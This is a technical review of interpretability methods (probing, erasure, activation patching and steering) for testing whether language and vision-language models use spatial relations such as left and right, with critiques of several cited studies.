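This comparison uses single-direction deletion, which shows where the model is sensitive to one particular direction but, by Jiang's own argument, does not test whether the model needs what the probe reads. The gap in readability is also smaller than the layer numbers suggest. In Pythia-160M, the probe came within half a point of its best score between layers 6 and 10, depending on the training run, so the score at layer 7 may have been almost as high as at layer 11. The losses varied by about 20 points between runs.

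Elazar and colleagues used erasure to compare layers, so their evidence is more direct, though it still rests on iterative projection. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions of hidden words most around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last. Probes could read this information accurately only toward the last layers. The damage at layer 3 suggests that BERT needs it well before the layers where a linear probe reads it best.

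A comparison like this also requires the probe to read the same vector that the deletion changes. For Pythia's last layer, common software returns the state after a final rescaling, while a deletion usually changes the state before it. This mismatch alone can make the probe and deletion results differ.

### Erasing something that goes together with the fact

Kumar and colleagues object that a deletion based on a probe inherits the probe's mistakes. Take the earlier example based on their proof, with the mug's side x = ±1, the naming order y = ±2 and a probe that computes x + 2y. Deleting the probe's direction from the state (x, y) gives

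h′ = ( (4x − 2y)/5, (y − 2x)/5 )

This is (0, 0) whenever side and naming order agree. Suppose the model's task is to say which object the question named first, so later layers read only y. The deletion then destroys the model's answer, even though those layers never use the mug's side. An amnesic probing study would wrongly report that the model needs the side.

Further rounds of projection cannot undo this damage, and each usually shrinks the state. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that iterative projection destroyed more of the information needed for the task when that information was more strongly correlated with the erased property. When the correlation was strong enough, the classifier was left guessing. Projection caused damage even when the classifier had not used the property.

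Deleting random directions does not address this objection, because it is unlikely to remove the naming order. Elazar and colleagues added another control that gives the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the label is enough to make up for what the deletion removed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy recovered to about 97 percent for all three properties after mean projection, but only to 87 percent for dependencies after iterative projection. The control is weakest when the label and the other feature are strongly correlated, because the returned label can then substitute for that feature too.

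More precise erasers do not solve the problem on their own either. If side and naming order agree in 80 percent of scenes, the average states for "left" and "right" differ by (2, 2.4), so mean projection also deletes part of the naming order. If they agree in only half the scenes, the difference is (2, 0), and mean projection leaves the naming order, y, unchanged. Balancing the scenes used to find the direction is therefore the best reply to Kumar and colleagues.

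### States the model never produces

A deletion may also harm the model by creating a state unlike any it normally computes. Harding notes that such a state can cause strange behaviour, which compounds over the remaining layers. Suppose the states for "left" average 11 along the deleted direction and those for "right" average 9. The formula for h′ sets both to 0, far outside the usual range. Setting them to the overall average of 10 removes the same information with a much smaller change:

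h′ = h − (w · (h − m)) w

where m is the average state. Even 10 may be unusual if the two groups are far apart, since few real scenes then fall between them.

Controls can show how much of the drop in performance comes from the disturbance itself. Deleting random directions is only a partial check, because it may move the states much less than deleting the probe's directions. For single directions, Jiang also used random ones that carried about the same variance as the probe's, and deleting them lowered performance by at most 0.4 percent. The controls for full erasure matched only the number of directions. A stricter control would move each state as far as the erasure does, but in directions unrelated to the fact. Harding's requirement that the output get worse in an expected way also helps, because a badly disturbed model is likely to make errors that have nothing to do with left and right.

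### Copies that remain elsewhere

Linear erasure leaves nonlinear information behind. After 35 rounds of projection had reduced the linear classifier to chance on the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered the gender association with 85.0 percent accuracy. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear too, so they may be able to use what remains. If linear erasure doesn't reduce the model's performance, the model may still depend on the relation in another form.

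Jiang reports that nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by at most 0.75 points at the main layers. This shows that a linear probe missed little before erasure, but not how much a nonlinear one could recover afterwards, so researchers should refit both kinds after erasing. Nonlinear information is harder to erase. *Shielded Representations* (2023) deletes directions found by a neural network instead of a linear probe, but Jiang cites earlier work in which erasure that stopped one nonlinear classifier from recovering the information did not stop another. In practice, the aim has to be the one in Harding's definition, to prevent the kinds of readout that the rest of the model could plausibly perform.

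Later layers can also restore the fact. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. In a vision-language model, erasing "left" from the last token's state does not change the image or question tokens, which the next layer can still attend to. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a model does not need a property if it keeps its accuracy after the property is removed. If researchers erase the property at only one reasoning stage, that conclusion holds only for the state at that stage. To test whether the model needs the relation at all, they can repeat the erasure at every later layer while blocking attention to the image and the question. If accuracy falls only when they add the block, the model can do without the relation in that state because it can get it again from the image or question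 tokens.

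## Changing what the probe reads to test whether the answer follows

Researchers can change a fact in a hidden state, say from "left" to "right", and see whether the answer changes to match. A matching change is more specific evidence than the loss of accuracy researchers look for when they erase the fact. But with only two possible answers, simply damaging the hidden state can produce the other answer about half the time, so these experiments need controls too.

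### Patching and steering

Patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Suppose the mug is on the left in picture A and on the right in picture B. Researchers run the model on A and save its state at one position and layer. They then run it on B, replace the corresponding state with the saved one, and let the later layers continue. If the model now answers "left", something in the saved state caused the change.

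A whole state contains much more than the mug's side, so researchers often patch only one direction w, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h_B + (w · h_A − w · h_B) w

The new state matches A along w and B in every other direction.

Steering doesn't need a second run. It adds a vector to the state, usually the difference between the average states for two labels, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α (m_left − m_right)

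If the answer changes to match the patched state, the later layers can use that state to produce the answer. They may not use it in ordinary runs, where the model may get the relation from somewhere else. The result is also ambiguous when the answer doesn't change as expected, as in the GPT-OSS grid world, because the model may get the fact from states that the patch leaves unchanged.

### The subspace illusion

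Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching one direction can change the answer even though the model never uses that direction. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, (x, y):

- x is +1 when the mug is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but no later layer reads x.
- y is 0 in every ordinary run, but if it were positive, later layers would answer "left".

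The model gets its answer from some other position. Suppose we patch from a "left" run, with state (1, 0), into a "right" run, with state (−1, 0), along the direction w = (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by √2 along w, so the patch adds √2 × w = (1, 1), and the new state is (0, 1). Because y is now positive, the model answers "left", as if w held the mug's side.

Patching either number alone does not have this effect. Patching only x gives (1, 0), which later layers treat like any other state with y = 0. Patching only y changes nothing, because y is 0 in both runs. Patching the whole state also gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. Patching along w changes the answer only because w combines x, which differs between the runs, with y, which affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues call x a disconnected direction and y a dormant one.

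The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the answer most. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on sentences in which a language model must work out which of two people receives something. Inside a feed-forward block, they found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. These blocks have many disconnected directions, which their output weights map to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that the hidden states between blocks, which most spatial studies change, are less prone to the illusion.

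Researchers disagree about how often this illusion occurs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition also rules out good explanations, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Either way, researchers can check for the illusion by also patching the whole state. If only the partial patch changes the answer, the direction is suspect. Steering with the difference between average states is also safer than steering with a direction found by searching for an effect. In the example, that difference lies entirely along x, so steering with it would correctly leave the answer unchanged.

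The model also never produces the patched state (0, 1) on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural states, and constructs cases where these states activate hidden pathways while seeming to confirm the researchers' hypothesis.

### Testing the next step as well as the answer

A steering vector may just push the model toward a particular word. To rule this out, researchers can test whether the model uses the changed fact correctly in its next step. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with a language model they had fine-tuned to write its current state after each move in a series. In one version of the task, the states correspond to the eight ways a square can lie after turns and flips.

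The researchers edited the hidden state at a written token, without changing the token itself, in a way equivalent to turning the square by 180 degrees. The model applied the next move to the turned square in 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent after random edits. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's next state usually changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model toward one answer would not have this effect, so the model was computing from the edited value. However, this model had learned to rely on written states because it was trained on them, and other models may not rely on them.

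Shih and colleagues also tested ordinary steering vectors on two language tasks, forming the past tense and translating into Spanish. The vectors worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's states with and without a proper demonstration of the task. At their natural size they had almost no effect. Steering can therefore produce the right output without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

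### Location vectors on object words

The main evidence that vision-language models answer spatial questions from readable location information comes from Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They began with mirror swaps, which patch states from a mirrored photograph into a run on the original with the same question. They measured the effect by the correct answer's probability P:

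shift = (P original − P patched) / (P original − P mirrored)

A shift of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model answered as if it had seen the mirrored photograph. Patching the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, as did patching all the text tokens in later layers. Patching only the words for the two objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. This is consistent with Salazar and colleagues' finding that relations move from the image to the question, and narrows down where in the question they arrive.

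As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the picture's colours instead of mirroring it. The shifts then ranged from about −20 to 20, which they interpret as noise. But recolouring hardly changes the answer, so the denominator of the shift is close to zero. Even a tiny effect then gives a huge number, so this control can't show that the colour patches had no effect.

Next, they looked for the form of the location information. They placed objects in a 4 × 4 grid over random backgrounds and recorded the hidden state at each object's word in the question. For each object, they subtracted its average state over all 16 cells, which removes what the word has in common everywhere. They then averaged the remainders over many objects. This gives one vector for each cell, which they call a spatial ID. If location simply adds to the word, then

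state at "mug" ≈ average state for "mug" + spatial ID of the mug's cell

In the middle layers of many models, the 16 vectors form a rough grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. A linear probe for position would work well on these states.

To test whether the models use spatial IDs, Kang and colleagues added the spatial ID of the wrong side to an object's word and subtracted that of the correct side. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between the two answers in a median of about 64 percent of cases, compared with 29.5 percent for random vectors of the same length. Completely scrambling the relation would reverse the preference in about half of cases, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison somewhat favors the spatial IDs, because Kang and colleagues report results from the three layers where the spatial IDs worked best and use the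 same layers for the random vectors.

Kang and colleagues also made very large changes, scaling each spatial ID to five times the length of the state they added it to. The difference between two of these vectors is about seven times as long as the state if they are at right angles, and ten times as long if they point in opposite directions. Kang and colleagues say that subtracting the opposing vector limits the length, but this is true only if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Given the findings of Shih and colleagues, a test with changes of natural size would be more convincing.

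Other controls support the claim that the information is specific to object words. This table shows how often the same vectors changed the preferred answer in four models:

| Model | Added to the object words | Added to "left" and "right" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81% | 48% |
| Qwen 7B | 72% | 48% |
| LLaVA 7B | 46% | 26% |
| LLaVA 13B | 48% | 15% |

In LLaVA, horizontal steering did not affect answers about "above" and "below", and vertical steering did not affect answers about "left" and "right". But vertical steering changed the model's choice between "in front" and "behind". The model apparently uses height in the picture to infer depth, the same shortcut that Min and colleagues found in photographs.

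Adding the correct spatial IDs at an early layer can also correct mistakes. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on generated scenes by 13.4 percent, but a LLaMA model's by only about 1 percent. By Harding's third criterion, this suggests that LLaVA's states sometimes misrepresent where an object is. The scenes closely resembled those used to derive the vectors, so the gain on photographs could be smaller. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that spatial IDs may be only one part of a more varied and nonlinear process.

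### Which object the question is about

Locations alone don't determine the answer. "Is the mug to the left or right of the book?" and "Is the book to the left or right of the mug?" have opposite answers for the same picture. The model also has to represent which object the question asks about (the target) and which object it is compared with (the reference). The answer is therefore a product of the objects' positions and their roles, and a linear probe may miss it even if it can read both.

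In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested locations and roles separately. They swapped the two objects' places in some pairs of runs and their roles in the question in others. The answers alone showed that models do not always handle both. On one set of photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 89 percent of questions correctly, but it got both versions of a question right only 81 percent of the time when the roles were swapped and 78 percent when the places were swapped.

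Song and colleagues then patched states between paired runs in three models. When the objects had changed places, the most effective place to patch moved from the image tokens in early layers to the object words in middle layers and the last token in late layers. When only the roles had changed, patching the image tokens had no effect, because those tokens come before the question and their states are identical in both runs. They used only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, so this path may not apply to errors.

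They also derived location vectors for the object words, much as Kang and colleagues did, and exchanged the two objects' vectors without changing the input. Here is how often the preferred answer reversed, at the best layer:

| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Written description of the scene | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Written description, underlying language model only | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

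Random vectors, vectors with shuffled labels and vectors for the other axis had much weaker effects. The last row shows that even models never trained on images form location vectors from text.

To find a direction for roles, Song and colleagues compared the state of the same object word when it was the target and when it was the reference. They averaged over two phrasings that name the objects in opposite orders, so that the direction would not just encode which object comes first. Pushing the two objects along this direction toward the wrong roles reduced the correct answer's lead more than random pushes did, while pushing them further toward the right roles helped. On real photographs and their descriptions, pushing toward the right roles raised the share of questions answered correctly in both roles by up to 8.8 points, with gains in all nine combinations of model and input. The researchers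 had derived the direction and chosen the strength of the push using only generated scenes, so the improvement is hard to attribute to chance or tuning.

A probe may correctly read "mug on the left" at the word "mug" even though the model answers wrongly because it confuses the roles. Testing the model with the roles reversed would reveal this confusion.

### Ten models, with and without reasoning

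Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, used Kang and colleagues' idea to test whether written reasoning changes the use of location information. Their questions ask which quarter of a photograph contains an object, with four lettered options. They tested ten models from five families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they changed the state at the object's word:

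h′ = h + α (C_target − C_source)

C_source is the average state for objects in the correct quarter, and C_target is the average for a wrong quarter that steering is meant to make the model choose. Both averages come from other examples, and α is usually 5. The main measure is the share of runs in which the target's letter gets the highest score, minus the same share for random vectors of equal length. A value of 0.10 means that the share was 10 percentage points higher with steering than with random vectors.

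When the prompt asked for only a letter, steering worked in all ten models. At the best layer, the effect ranged from 0.081 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.325 for Janus-Pro-7B, so most answers still did not follow the change. Steering toward a quarter along the wrong axis, or at a different word, had almost no effect.

Steering had little effect in the first layers and peaked between layers 8 and 32, depending on the model. Wang and Xu conclude that the location is present at the object word well before it affects the answer. But they did not probe those early layers, and rely on earlier work for the claim that the location is present there. Their steering vector is a difference between averages, so it would be small and have little effect if the location had not yet reached the word. Kang and colleagues' mirror swaps make this late arrival plausible, because object words mattered only in the middle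 layers. The steering effect can also appear early, as on photographs from a second dataset, GQA, where it was already about 0.08 at layer 4 in all four models with detailed results.

When "Let's think step by step" replaced the instruction to answer with a letter, the effect at the object word fell to 0.006 or less at every layer in eight of the ten models. It stayed at 0.120 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and dropped from 0.168 to 0.042 in InternVL2.5-8B. Wang and Xu describe this as reasoning closing off a route from the location to the answer.

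But they took these scores at the first token after the prompt, when the model is about to start a sentence. Li, Qiu and Xu found that the scores of option letters mean little at that point. Wang and Xu therefore ran a control on three models. They let each model write its reasoning, stopped just before the answer letter, and steered the object word there. The table shows the share of answers moved to the target at layer 16, with the average rise in the target letter's score in brackets, both relative to noise:

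| Model | Letter only | Reasoning prompt, first token | Reasoning prompt, just before the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.168 (0.86) | 0.002 (0.15) | 0.125 (0.43) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.156 (1.25) | 0.120 (0.50) | 0.011 (0.31) |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.236 (1.85) | 0.000 (0.42) | −0.005 (0.54) |

The target letter's score rises in every case, so the location information still has some influence. In LLaVA, most of the effect on answers returns once the model is ready to answer. In the other two models, almost no answers change at that point. The models wrote their reasoning without steering, so the text may have stated the true location and outweighed the steering.

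Steering that starts before the model writes anything can also alter the reasoning. When steering started this early, the fraction of LLaVA's final answers that moved to the target was 0.117 with the reasoning prompt and 0.106 without it. For InternVL3-14B, which also showed no effect at the first token, the fractions were 0.067 and 0.072. In these models at least, reasoning delays the effect of the location but does not remove it. The zero for InternVL3-8B is also uncertain, because Wang and Xu report a starting value of 0.095 in a separate experiment with the same layer, word, prompt and strength.

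The effect at the first token returned in all ten models with a prompt to look at the image, describe where they see the object, and "then answer with only the letter". The effect ranged from 0.022 to 0.403. Wang and Xu attribute its return to the instruction to look at the image. However, the visual prompts and the letter-only prompt both include a request for only a letter, which "Let's think step by step" lacks, so that request could explain the whole difference. Adding the request to the step-by-step prompt would separate the two explanations.

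Janus produced the 0.403, which Wang and Xu describe as 5.8 times its letter-only value of 0.069 at the same layer. The letter-only prompt reached 0.325 at its best layer, so the visual prompt raised the peak by about a quarter.

Janus is also the model whose scores and answers disagree most. When the models generated up to 128 tokens under the letter-only prompt, steering toward wrong quarters lowered the other nine models' accuracy by 9 to 21 points. Janus stayed at 50.0 percent, and under the visual prompt it rose from 57.5 to 60.3 percent. Wang and Xu suggest that its answers depend on a pathway that their vectors do not reach. Another possible reason is that they steered Janus at layer 16 in this test, since steering on GQA moved 31.5 percent of its answers at layer 12 but only 0.2 percent at layer 16. Repeating the accuracy test at layer 12 would show whether the choice of layer explains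 the disagreement.

### Right answers from failed reasoning

Patching can also test whether a state from the middle of a chain of thought contains useful information that the model failed to apply. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried this on 1,319 school arithmetic problems. They saved the hidden states from a run with written reasoning. Then they told the model to give only the final number, replaced the state at the last token of this prompt with one saved state from the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half the layers.

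| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Right when told to answer directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's reasoning failed on 211 problems, and at least one patch recovered the right answer on 205 of them. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that even failed reasoning often contains enough information to solve the problem.

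The 99.5 percent counts a problem as recovered if any patch works, and there are many patches. A chain of 150 tokens, patched at 16 layers, gives 2,400 attempts. If each had an independent chance q of success, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

With k = 2,400 independent patches, a success rate of 0.2 percent per patch would recover 99 percent of problems. Real patches are not independent, since neighbouring tokens and layers have similar states, but the share of problems recovered still depends on how many patches are tried.

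The rate per patch is more informative. In Llama's failed chains, an average of 12.6 percent of patches gave the right answer, with a median of 8.1 percent. That is too often to be a rare accident, but it is not far from Llama's 8.7 percent accuracy across all problems when it answers directly. A fair comparison would use its direct accuracy on the same 211 problems, which is probably lower because they are harder.

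As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each saved state with a random vector of the same length. The answer was still right in 20.7 percent of cases, so the content of the state matters for most successful patches. They left out failed patches because noise could turn some of them into successes by chance. But the 99.5 percent figure also includes chance successes, so its baseline must include them. Even the restricted control produced an average of about 135 successful random patches per problem (65,000 × 0.207 / 100). Unless these are concentrated in a few easy problems, searching through random vectors would also recover the right answer for a large share of the 100 problems.

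It is also unclear what a successful patch transfers. The prompt forbids written steps, but many patches made the model write them anyway. When Llama wrote full reasoning after a patch, it was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent when it gave only a short answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, although the model had done little of the calculation by then. When Llama had enough room to write, the best single early location recovered 71 to 80 percent of all problems, not far below its normal accuracy with reasoning. Such a patch may simply make the model start reasoning again, which would give it a second attempt at a problem it usually solves.

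Two further baselines would help to show whether a successful patch restarts the model's reasoning or supplies a solution already hidden in the patched state. Researchers could patch in a state from the reasoning about a different problem, which could trigger reasoning but could not contain the right solution. They could also let the model reason afresh many times on each failed problem and count the problems on which at least one attempt succeeds. If each fresh attempt had a 10 percent chance of being right, 20 independent attempts would include a right answer for about 88 percent of problems. The same uncertainty affects the later study by Mehrafarin and Konstas. Its probes predict which patches succeed, even after controls for position, but they may partly be detecting states that restart the reasoning.

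For the mug and the book, searching over many patches would be even more misleading, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance that flips a wrong answer counts as a success. Researchers should use separate scenes to choose one layer and one reasoning stage in advance. They can then compare the patch with one from reasoning about the mirrored picture. If the state carries the relation, the two patches should push the answer in opposite directions.
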